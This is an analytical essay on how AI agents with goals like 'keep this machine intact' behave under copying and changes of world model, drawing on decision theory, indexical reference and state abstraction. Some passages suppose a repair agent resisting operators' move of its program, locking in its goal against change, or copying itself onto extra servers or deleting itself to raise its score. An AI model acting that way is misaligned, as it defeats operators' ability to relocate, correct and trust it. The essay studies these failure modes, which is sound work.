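The repair supports his claim. Suppose that whichever procedure one copy picks, the other picks the same one with probability r. A then survives with probability 0.2 + 0.7r given that the first copy picks x, and 0.2 + 0.4r given that it picks y, so x is better whenever r is above zero. An evidential reasoner can therefore see itself as one piece of hardware, and the other copy as a separate piece that tends to behave the same way, and still pick x.

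In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A causal reasoner gains $1,000 by defecting whatever she expects her twin to do, so two causal reasoners both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evidential reasoners cooperate, as functional reasoners do. They object to evidential reasoning because of other cases, such as one that Levinstein and Soares call XOR Blackmail.

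In that case, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential reasoner pays. A functional reasoner refuses, because the termites don't depend on the output of her decision function. This is a good reason to doubt evidential reasoning, but it doesn't show that the homeowner is an algorithm.

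Many philosophers would reject the functional answer as well. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends the causal view of Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor has already put $1,000,000 in one box only if it expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. When the boxes are transparent, the causal reasoner takes both because that always yields $1,000 more than taking only the first. People who take one box mostly end up richer, but on the causal view that doesn't make their choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, because they judge a decision theory by how well its followers do.

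Success alone is weak evidence that a theory is right about what an agent is, though. A theory that treated everyone with the same genes as one agent would also get identical twins to cooperate, but it would fail as soon as one twin reasoned differently from the other. Shared code and inputs are a better basis for cooperation because they predict what the other copy will do, and a physicalist can use that prediction too.

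*Can subjunctive dependence emerge from a simplicity prior* offers an argument based on simplicity rather than winnings. If two physical systems compute the same function, an agent can store the function once and record how each system depends on it. An agent that prefers simple models might therefore come to see itself as an algorithm without any help from its designers. As with the two calculators, seeing itself this way gives it no reason to lose track of which machine is which.

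Another defence is that treating a decision as a computation's output makes it precise. An AI that knows its own source code can define the consequences of choosing x as whatever follows from the statement "S returns x". It could hardly do the same with a complete physical description of itself, because it will never have one. DiGiovanni answers that "decision" may be a vague concept, which agents can reason about without an exact definition. The defence is also of little use to people. Dai's later essay, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists as an open problem how humans, who can't read their own source code, should reason about such correlations.

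The algorithmic definition is also not yet precise. If S in fact returns x, then "S returns y" is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5, but the agent still has to work out what would follow from it. Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together. The lack of a theory of similarity would matter if the copy on machine B had missed a software update. An evidential reasoner could just lower r a little, while a functional reasoner would need to know whether the two copies still counted as running the same function.

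*Anthropic Decision Theory* describes a link between copies that doesn't require them to be one thing. Agents may hold beliefs about how their decisions are related, and some of these beliefs are true if the agents hold them. For example, if both repair agents believe they will choose alike, and each acts on that belief, they both pick x.

None of these positions requires revising U = a, because they disagree about the decider and not about the server. However, Dai's essay points out that the utility function in updateless decision theory has no place for indexical values, whose object depends on who holds them. The instruction to keep machine A intact avoids this problem as long as both copies take "machine A" to mean the same server. If their operators had written "this machine", the copies would take it to mean different servers.

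## What happens to goals about “this machine”?

Suppose the operators install the repair agent on both servers and write its goal as "keep the machine you run on intact". This goal is indexical because it relies on a word such as "this", "here" or "you". The copy on machine A has the utility function a, and the copy on machine B has b. Their code is identical, but each would send a single spare part to its own machine. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) compares such agents to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, they would no longer be identical.

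Philosophers first studied this feature of indexical words in beliefs. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I".

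A more detailed description doesn't help. Perry imagines thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have had to believe that he was that philosopher. And if he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead, the description wouldn't have fitted him, even though he would still have been right that he was making a mess.

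An agent with the goal U = a also needs beliefs about which machine it is on. If it learns that machine A is overheating, and it can only turn up its own fan, it has to work out whether it is on A. But its address affects only what it should do, since it prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1) wherever it is. An agent with the goal "keep this machine intact" needs its address even to know which of the two states it prefers.

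Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that the whole topic of essential indexicals is an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some, at least in the sense he had in mind. The fan example requires only that facts about A are no use to an agent that can't connect A with its own controls.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that the object of a belief or desire is a property that the thinker ascribes to itself. He imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every true proposition, Lewis concludes that they lack knowledge of their own properties, such as living on the tallest mountain.

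On this account, an agent that wants A to be intact wants to live in a world where A is intact, which is true of both copies or neither. An agent that wants "this machine" to be intact wants to be on an intact machine, which can be true of only one copy. Its utility function must therefore depend on the agent's position as well as the state of the world. The state (1, 0) is worth 1 from A's position and 0 from B's. Updateless decision theory evaluates only whole histories of the world, so indexical goals don't fit into it.

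### Which machine does a computation run on?

The phrase "the machine I run on" implies that there is only one. An agent that takes itself to be the computation runs on machines A and B at the same time, so for this agent the phrase refers to a set of machines. Its designers then have to decide how many machines in the set must survive.

| State (a, b) | Some machine: max(a, b) | Every machine: min(a, b) | Fraction intact: (a + b)/2 |
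|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) only A intact | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) only B intact | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these functions give (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same value, so none gives the agent a reason to prefer putting the spare part in A. As with the 100 simulations, the functions differ in how they rank a gamble. Suppose one repair is certain to save exactly one machine, and another has an even chance of saving both or neither. An agent that wants some machine to survive chooses the sure repair, and one that cares about the fraction of machines that survive is indifferent. An agent that wants every machine to survive chooses the gamble, because saving only one has no value to it.

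The designers also have to say when the agent lists the machines. A broken machine runs nothing, so if the list contains only machines that run the agent now, in state (0, 1) it contains only B. Every machine on the list is then intact, and the agent scores 1 on all three readings. It could also improve its score by deleting itself from any machine that was about to fail. If the list instead keeps A but also adds new machines, the agent could copy itself to five intact servers and raise the fraction from 1/2 to 6/7 without repairing anything. Freezing the list on the day of the instruction prevents both problems, but the goal is then about two specific machines, whatever the agent runs on later.

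### Dai's three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai came to a similar problem by asking how anyone can be selfish. People seem to care about themselves more than about others, although nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent:

1. Its utility depends on its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects to receive as input. A repair agent of this kind might care about the readings from the sensors on its own machine.
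2. Its utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, and its makers include a detailed description of the agent from the start. For a server, the description could include a serial number, which makes the goal U = a.
3. Its utility depends on the state of the world but narrows as it learns. It starts by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. A repair agent might start with a + b and drop b once it reads A's address.

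Only the second design is reflectively consistent, meaning the agent wouldn't want to replace its way of deciding. Dai's first reason is that agents with the other two designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss case in which an updateless agent pays. Before the toss, they would have wanted to bind themselves to pay.

A reader objected that counterfactual mugging doesn't seem to have a right answer. Dai responded with a simpler case. Someone is about to copy an egoist who regards both copies as his future. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other copy. If he gives each copy equal weight, that policy is worth 1 to him, and the selfish one is worth 1/2. But the chooser will feel only its own pleasure, so it will take the single unit.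 The egoist can foresee this, so he has a reason to turn himself into another kind of agent before the copying.

This is a better argument than the mugging because it doesn't require anyone to care about worlds that never happened. It also works for servers. Suppose the operators copy a program from A to B, and one copy must then choose between adding one month to the life of its own machine and adding two months to the life of the other. An agent of the second design, with A's serial number in its goal, gives A one month if it is running on A and two months if it is running on B. The original program would have approved of either choice. With the third design, a copy that hasn't read its address still values both machines, so it gives the other machine two months. After reading the address, it gives its own machine one month instead.

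Dai expects an AI of the third design to notice this and convert itself to the second, with a fixed copy of its current values. A repair agent that does this before reading its address keeps a + b permanently, while one that does it afterwards keeps a or b. Dai thinks a human might instead treat the narrowing as a mistake and undo it by returning to earlier values. Someone who returned to their values from before the first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai leaves open which of these people should do. The choice is easier for a server, because its operators can say whether they wanted both machines kept or only one.

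Another reader proposed treating the third design as a case of value learning, in which an agent has incomplete information about its own goal. Such an agent would expect to learn more, so it would give weights to several possible goals and adjust them as it observed more, rather than fix its current best guess. The reader thought this led back to the second design. The proposal works for an agent that is already on A and just hasn't checked its address. It helps less before the copying, because one of the agent's future copies will be on A and the other on B, so there isn't yet one machine for the agent to find out about.

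### Nesov's file offset

Vladimir Nesov replied to Dai that an agent can care about itself without a description of itself, because a pointer is enough. He compared the pointer to a file offset, a number that marks a position in a file. The same offset marks different data on somebody else's computer, but it still marks the right data if you carry your own computer to another room. A brain can refer to its owner in the same way, because it is inside him.

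Nesov's comparison also shows when a pointer fails. If staff move server A to a different rack with the program still on it, "this machine" still means A. If they copy the program to B, the new copy protects B. If they move the program from A to B, nothing protects A any more, even though the goal's text hasn't changed.

An agent on A that cares about A would have a reason to prevent this, because by its present standards the move would replace it with an agent that has the wrong goal. It could resist the move, or it could read its machine's serial number and store that in its goal in place of "this machine". Nesov points out that an agent can learn about itself through memory and records of its behaviour, in principle to any level of detail, so the agent can use a pointer to get a description when it needs one. But it has to make the replacement before the move, because afterwards it would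 read B's serial number.

The agent also doesn't have to run on the machine it protects. In the discussion of Dai's post, someone asks about an agent that its owner carries in a backpack, or one that works over the internet. Nesov sees no difficulty in a consistent agent that cares about one particular individual other than itself. A repair agent on a remote server could do the operators' job with the goal U = a, but if it were told to protect the machine it runs on, it would look after the wrong server.

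### Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness

Dai's copying case leaves open what a selfish agent should value after being copied. Armstrong examines this with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. After a fair coin toss, an incubator creates one person if the coin landed heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it landed tails. Nobody sees the coin. Each person can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails.

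Armstrong's anthropic decision theory bases decisions on the ordinary chances of the coin, the fact that identical people will decide alike, and what each person values. It doesn't use the probability of tails for someone who wakes up in one of these rooms. Philosophers usually start with that probability, and they disagree about whether it is 1/2 or 2/3. Somebody who adds up everyone's gains expects ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2, and buys at any price below 2/3 of a pound. Somebody who cares about the average gain expects ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, and buys only below 50p.

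A selfish person could do either, depending on what she counts as herself. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about her own body, so nothing that happens in a world with only Snow White matters to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whoever has her mind in that world, so she counts Snow White's loss as her own.

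| Outcome if everyone buys | Chance | Value if physically selfish | Value if psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |

At a price of 60p, the physically selfish Beauty buys the coupon and the psychologically selfish one refuses it. A program could face the same choice if the coin decided whether it started on one server or two. If a program only ever runs on one server, protecting that hardware and protecting whatever machine runs the program require the same actions, so its past behaviour can't show which of the two "this machine" meant.

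Selfishness also makes the theory harder to defend. An unselfish Beauty could commit all her future copies to a policy in advance, because they will share her goal. Selfish copies want different things, so Armstrong needs a further principle requiring agents to choose alike in any two situations with the same linked decisions and the same payoffs. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that this brings in evidential reasoning. He replies that even causal agents would want other people and their own future copies to follow the principle. That is a good reason to agree to the principle beforehand, but a weaker reason for a copy that already exists and cares only about itself to follow it.

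Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. He would start with an agent's preferences and infer a useful notion of identity from them, whereas the usual approach is to work out who the agent is and then what it should want. If he is right, the operators can't learn which machine the repair agent ought to protect by studying what the agent really is.

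### Algorithmic idealism and the missing fact

Armstrong's physically selfish Beauty assumes there is a fact about which body is hers. The physicist Markus Müller rejects this assumption for identical copies. His theory, *Algorithmic idealism*, starts with the question of what an agent should expect to experience next, and treats the external world as emerging from the answer. It postulates that an agent at a given moment is fully described by its self state, an abstract pattern such as a string of bits. It also postulates that the chance of each possible next state depends only on the present one, and equals the chance that a universal method of induction would assign it.

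In Müller's simplest model, the string grows one bit at a time. The chance of each new bit is the probability that a universal computer, fed random input, would print that bit after printing the string so far. Regular patterns therefore tend to continue. After a run of n ones, the chance that the next bit is a zero is roughly 1/n for most values of n. The calculation doesn't include the number of physical copies of the string.

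Müller applies this to Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations of matter, complete with false memories. In a large enough universe, they could vastly outnumber ordinary brains, hence the usual worry that you are probably one of them. Müller considers it a category mistake to say that you are either the ordinary brain or the Boltzmann brain. He says you are the pattern that both contain, "the equivalence class of all these realizations". Since induction extends the regularities in your memories, you should expect life on Earth to go on as usual, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

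On this view, two repair agents with identical self states have no fact to discover about whether they are on A or B, and "this machine" doesn't yet refer to either. Once one copy reads A's address and the other reads B's, their self states differ. Müller holds that what an agent should expect never depended on its location, in reply to the natural objection that the first copy must have been on A all along. He still allows ordinary questions about location. A patient who asks "Where am I?" can rephrase this using his name and ID number, which makes it a question about facts in the world. An agent that has read its serial number can do the same.

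The dispute has little effect on behaviour before the agents read their addresses. A copy that believes it is on one of the machines, but doesn't know which, gives each a probability of 1/2, so its expected utility is the average of a and b. An agent that identifies with the computation and cares about the fraction of machines intact maximises the same average. Once they read their addresses, the first agent maximises only a or only b, while the second can go on counting both machines. Müller's theory gives no reason to prefer the fraction over the other two readings, because it concerns what agents should expect and includes no utility function.

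It could matter a great deal to an agent that wanted only to go on existing. Müller imagines a simulated person, Charlie, whose simulation receives nothing from outside. If someone shuts the simulation down, he argues, Charlie's own future is essentially unaffected, because her self state still makes the same next states likely. He compares the simulation to a movie, which you can destroy without harming the characters. An agent that believed this would have little reason to protect either server in order to survive. It would still have a reason to protect A if its goal were U = a, since Müller accepts that everyday facts are the same for all observers, and these would include whether a server is broken.

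There isn't much evidence for the theory's claims about copies. Nobody else could check them, because a copy would remember being the original whether or not the original's experience had continued in it. Müller argues that the theory's agreement with physics in ordinary cases is some reason to trust it. But his simplest model can't represent forgetting, because each string contains all the earlier ones. He describes this "erasure problem" as unsolved in the 2026 version of *Algorithmic idealism*. It is a serious gap for programs, which lose memory whenever someone restores them from an old backup. The revised version of another paper on the theory, *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), acknowledges that the first version described the view too strongly, and now treats the view as an active research programme.

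The operators can put A's serial number in the goal of both copies without waiting for a solution. Each copy then has the same reason to protect A, whether or not it accepts Müller's account of what it is, as long as its world model still contains a separate machine with that number.

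## Can the goal be translated into a model that merges the machines?

A serial number in the goal helps only while the agent's world model contains something with that number. Suppose the repair agent rebuilds its model around computations and keeps two states, "P is running" and "P is not running". The operators' goal, U = a, assigned values to the four old states (a, b). The agent now needs values for the two new states, which should agree with the old values.

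### The exact condition

Let q be the function that takes each old state to the new state that replaces it. A new utility function V carries U over exactly if V(q(s)) = U(s) for every old state s. Such a V exists if and only if U gives equal values to all the old states that q merges. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose V exists and q merges the states s and t, so that q(s) = q(t). Then U(s) = V(q(s)) = V(q(t)) = U(t), so U gives merged states equal values.
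2. Suppose U gives equal values to the states in each merged group. Let V of each new state be the value that its group shares. Then V(q(s)) = U(s) for every s.

In the two-state model, q maps (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "P is running" and (0, 0) to "P is not running".

| Goal | Values of the three merged states | Does it carry over exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep P running somewhere: max(a, b) | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
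| Keep machine A intact: a | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| Keep as many machines as possible: a + b | 2, 1, 1 | No |

When the condition fails, an obvious repair is to average a over the possible states of the machines. Suppose the agent believes that, if P is running, the probability is 0.9 that both machines are intact, 0.05 that only A is, and 0.05 that only B is. The average value of a is 0.9 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.95, so the agent gives "P is running" a fixed value of 0.95. If A later breaks while B keeps running, the agent still scores the world at 0.95, although its value under the operators' goal is 0.

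This can reverse the agent's choices. Suppose both machines are failing and there is one spare part, which works with probability 0.9 in machine A and 0.95 in machine B. The machine that doesn't get the part is lost. The agent scores repairing A at 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and repairing B at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so it repairs B. Under the operators' goal, repairing A is worth 0.9 and repairing B is worth 0.

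The average was correct when the agent calculated it, and it would have stayed correct if no action could change the proportions inside the merged state. But after a successful repair of B, the probability that only B is intact is 1. To calculate a new average for each plan, the agent would need separate probabilities for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which its new model doesn't include.

### De Blanc's method

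De Blanc proposes to calculate the average from the structure of the two models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a matrix gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A single separate matrix gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models use the same actions and the same sensor readings.

The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so it might send a new state to two old states with a probability of 0.5 each. The value of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the models work, whatever labels their states have. If the two models are nearly the same, φ should be close to a one-to-one match. The search goes as follows:

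1. Start with a guess for φ and for a second map, φ⁻¹, which goes from old states to new ones. Despite its name, φ⁻¹ doesn't have to be a true inverse.
2. For each action, predict the result in the new model by a detour. Translate the new state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly, then do the same in the other direction.
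3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.
4. Add up all the discrepancies, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

The detour comes from bisimulation, a notion in computer science for two systems that can each simulate the other. De Blanc measures the discrepancies by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and r the approximation, the divergence D(p‖r) is the sum of p × log(p/r) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two agree, and infinite if r rules out something that can happen. Write T₀ and T₁ for an action's matrices in the old and new models, and R₀ and R₁ for the sensor matrices. The method minimises D(T₁‖φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀‖φT₁φ⁻¹), summed over all actions, plus D(R₁‖R₀φ) + D(R₀‖R₁φ⁻¹). (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the sensor terms, but its text describes this version.)

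De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and it can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. This is the old model's matrix for moving right:

| | From square 1 | From square 2 | From square 3 | From square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To square 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
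| **To square 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **To square 3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **To square 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The new matrix has the same pattern with one more row and column. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several different stopping points, and the best of ten runs produced this φ:

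| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old square 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old square 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility was 1 on square 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the new utility is 1 on square 5 and 0 elsewhere. The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

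De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This holds fairly well for the old squares, since old square 2 comes back as itself with probability 0.851. But the new middle square comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours. If the goal had been to stand on old square 2, the agent would now give new square 2 a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The right end translates well because the agent can see it and moving right has no effect there.

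### Which machine did the goal mean?

Suppose the repair agent's new model still has two machines but calls them unit 1 and unit 2. De Blanc's method can't determine which of them is A if A and B are interchangeable, so that every action and every sensor treats them alike. Any map that matches unit 1 with A has a counterpart that matches unit 2 with A, and both get the same score. The names can't break the tie because φ isn't allowed to depend on labels, so which map the program ends up with depends on its random starting point.

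Any difference in how the machines work within the model can break the tie. For example, a warning lamp might light only when A fails, a command might deliver the spare part to A, or A might break down more often than B. A serial number also works if the agent can scan it, because the scan is a sensor reading.

Such differences don't help once the new model has merged the machines. In the model that records only whether P runs twice, once or nowhere, the map φ has to send "P runs once" to (1, 0) with some probability p and to (0, 1) with probability 1 − p. The goal U = a then gives the three new states the values 1, p and 0. This is the goal max(a, b) if p is 1, min(a, b) if p is 0, and (a + b)/2 if p is 1/2. So the translation produces one of the three readings of "the machine I run on", or something in between. A warning lamp could change p, but "P runs once" would still have a single value,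 whichever machine was running.

For interchangeable machines, de Blanc's criterion sets p to 1/2. Setting p to 0 or 1 would rule out a state that can occur, which makes the divergence infinite. Any other uneven split worsens the predictions for one state more than it improves them for the other. The method therefore turns the goal of keeping machine A intact into the goal of maximizing the fraction of machines that are intact.

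Replacing U = a with U = (a + b)/2 does no harm while the machines are interchangeable. If no action or sensor separates them, and the agent has no other information that favours one, then A is as likely as B to survive under any plan, so (a + b)/2 has the same expected value as a. But suppose somebody later gives the agent a spare part that could repair either machine but not both. If the agent has already discarded U = a, it will have no preference about which machine to repair.

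De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. The paper also suggests that programmers could translate the goal into every model the agent might adopt before switching the agent on. For the servers, they would see that "P runs once" gets a value of 1/2 and could ask whether anybody wanted that.

### Letting the goal limit the merging

An alternative is to check the goal before merging anything. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, have studied this as state abstraction. They usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), with states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state.

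*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the ways of merging states by what they preserve. A later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarises the results. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.

| What the merging preserves | Is the best policy in the merged model also best in the original? |
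|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

The strictest version is a form of bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it so that two states can merge only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving into each merged group. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a relation that compares rooms by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper.

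Suppose the repair agent receives a reward equal to a at every step. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) bring rewards of 1 and 0, so they can't merge. The agent can merge (1, 1) with (1, 0), and (0, 1) with (0, 0), as long as the condition of machine B never affects machine A. An agent that simplified its model by this rule would forget about B, which is sensible if the goal is to protect A.

The requirement about transitions also matters, even for the goal that survives the merging. With a reward of max(a, b), all three states in which P is running bring the same reward. But suppose each machine independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing each month. P then has a 1 per cent chance of stopping if both machines are intact, and a 10 per cent chance if only one is. An agent that merged all three states would still have the right goal, but it couldn't tell that a backup server makes P less likely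 to stop, so it would see no reason to pay for one.

At the other extreme, a merging that preserves only the best action can be too loose. If an engineer is available, the best action may be to call her no matter which machine has failed, so this standard would let the agent merge (1, 0) with (0, 1). The two states still have different values, and a plan that compares them could go wrong. Requiring exact equality is often too strict, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys work on how much value an agent loses by merging states that are only similar. This work helps little when the goal is U = a, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at opposite ends of its scale.

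*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a version of state abstraction that includes reward and a "reward free" version that looks only at how states change. An agent that used the reward-free version could merge interchangeable machines whatever its goal was. The agent's observations may still prevent the merging. Under the definition in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), merged states must produce the same observations, so a warning lamp for A alone would keep the agent from merging the machines.

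Neural networks make this harder to control, because their designers don't usually choose which states to merge. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that one can treat a network's internal features as a state abstraction. The reward then affects the merging only through training. If A and B never failed separately during training, the rewards would not have trained the network to represent them separately.

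Walsh and colleagues' algorithm deals with this cautiously. It solves several practice tasks, finds which state features each one depends on, and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one. If one practice task depended on which server had failed, the agent would keep that distinction for later tasks. They acknowledge that if there are few practice tasks, or the new task is unusual, the algorithm may drop a feature the agent needs.

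### Diamonds and servers

Much of the discussion of changing world models concerns a different sort of goal. The usual example is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent that tries to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond with four other carbon atoms. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what such a goal refers to in a model the designers didn't foresee.

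Suppose the agent's first model treats atoms as basic, and the agent then learns about protons and neutrons. The natural response is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. The condition for merging isn't a problem here, because the new model is more detailed than the old one. As long as each arrangement of nuclei corresponds to one arrangement of atoms, the agent can give it the value that arrangement of atoms had in the old model.

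The new model draws distinctions that the old definition doesn't cover. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. It isn't obvious whether it counts under the old definition, so the goal has several reasonable versions that conflict. A similar question comes up for people who care about persons and then meet a chimpanzee, which has some of the mental abilities they associate with persons but lacks others.

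The repair agent has the opposite problem, since its new model removes a distinction that its goal depends on. Goals about kinds of thing usually don't need that distinction, so they can still be expressed after the merge. For example, swapping two equal diamonds doesn't change the total amount of diamond, so a diamond maximiser can use a model that records only how many there are. Likewise, a count of the runs of P is enough for max(a, b) and a + b, but not for U = a.

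Solutions designed for diamonds may therefore fail for servers. One idea is to search each new model for anything with the right internal structure, such as the right nuclei with the right bonds. This would work just as well if diamonds turned out to be patterns of computation, provided the agent knew which pattern to look for. But such a search is meant to find every diamond. A search for servers with A's structure would also find B, and the agent would still need a way to choose between them.

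### Keeping the original model

Perhaps the agent shouldn't translate its goal at all. It could build any models it liked to make predictions, but always assign value in terms of the model it started with. People seem to do something like this. A chemist who loses her wedding ring wants that ring back rather than a replacement, even though she knows it's made of the same kind of atoms as any other gold.

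This looks easy for the repair agent. It can use a single model of P to predict what both machines will output, and keep the four states (a, b) for judging plans. But it has to keep the two models connected so that it can estimate how likely A is to survive under each plan. If its predictive model has lost all information about which machine is which, the agent can only go back to its old proportions of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and it makes the same mistakes as the agent with the fixed average.

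One argument against keeping the original model is that it may be false. Suppose the diamond maximiser can consider only universes made of classical atoms, the kind physicists believed in before they knew about nuclei. It then sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. Its simplest remaining hypothesis may be that it lives inside an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the nonexistent universe outside that computer.

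Letting the agent consider other kinds of physics doesn't help if its utility function is still defined in terms of basic carbon atoms. No realistic model contains any, so the function would give every outcome in those models a value of zero. The agent would then act only to improve outcomes in the very unlikely case that atoms are basic after all. Neither agent would have an obvious point at which to notice a problem, because its utility function always returns a number.

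A milder version could happen to the servers. Suppose the data centre pools its hardware, and "machine A" becomes the name of a share in the pool. The agent's original model still has a variable a, and the status message that used to set it still arrives every minute. But A's status can now be "fine" without depending on any particular box being intact.

These objections are strongest when the agent changes its model because the old one was wrong. An agent that merges A and B to save memory hasn't found an error in its old model. There are still two servers, each either intact or broken, so the four states are still accurate. The agent has good reason to keep them for judging plans, at least until it encounters a case like the pooled hardware.

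The repair agent could also ask its operators, since it can still find them after merging two servers. A diamond maximiser might be unable to ask its programmers if its definition of "programmer" also depended on atoms that its new model doesn't contain. The repair agent can use the exact condition to decide when to ask, by checking whether states have different values before it merges them.

### Natural latents

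All these methods compare an old model with a particular new one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that a concept will translate into another model without knowing what that model will be. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the model uses but that nobody observes directly. The theorem involves three conditions:

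- **Agreement:** Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** each agent's latent accounts for everything that links X₁ and X₂. Once the agent knows the latent, learning about X₁ gives it no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The theorem assumes agreement and that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

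In one direction of the proof, all the information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be read off either part, so it belongs to that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. In the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for its own link with X₂. He can use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it can be read off either part, as redundancy requires.

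The conditions can hold approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then repeats the process. The two medians usually match. Given the second batch of flips, the average uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

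Some systems have no natural latent. An informal forum post, also called *Natural Latents*, gives the example of three flips of a biased coin. The bias explains what the flips have in common, but a single flip isn't enough to determine it, and no other candidate works either.

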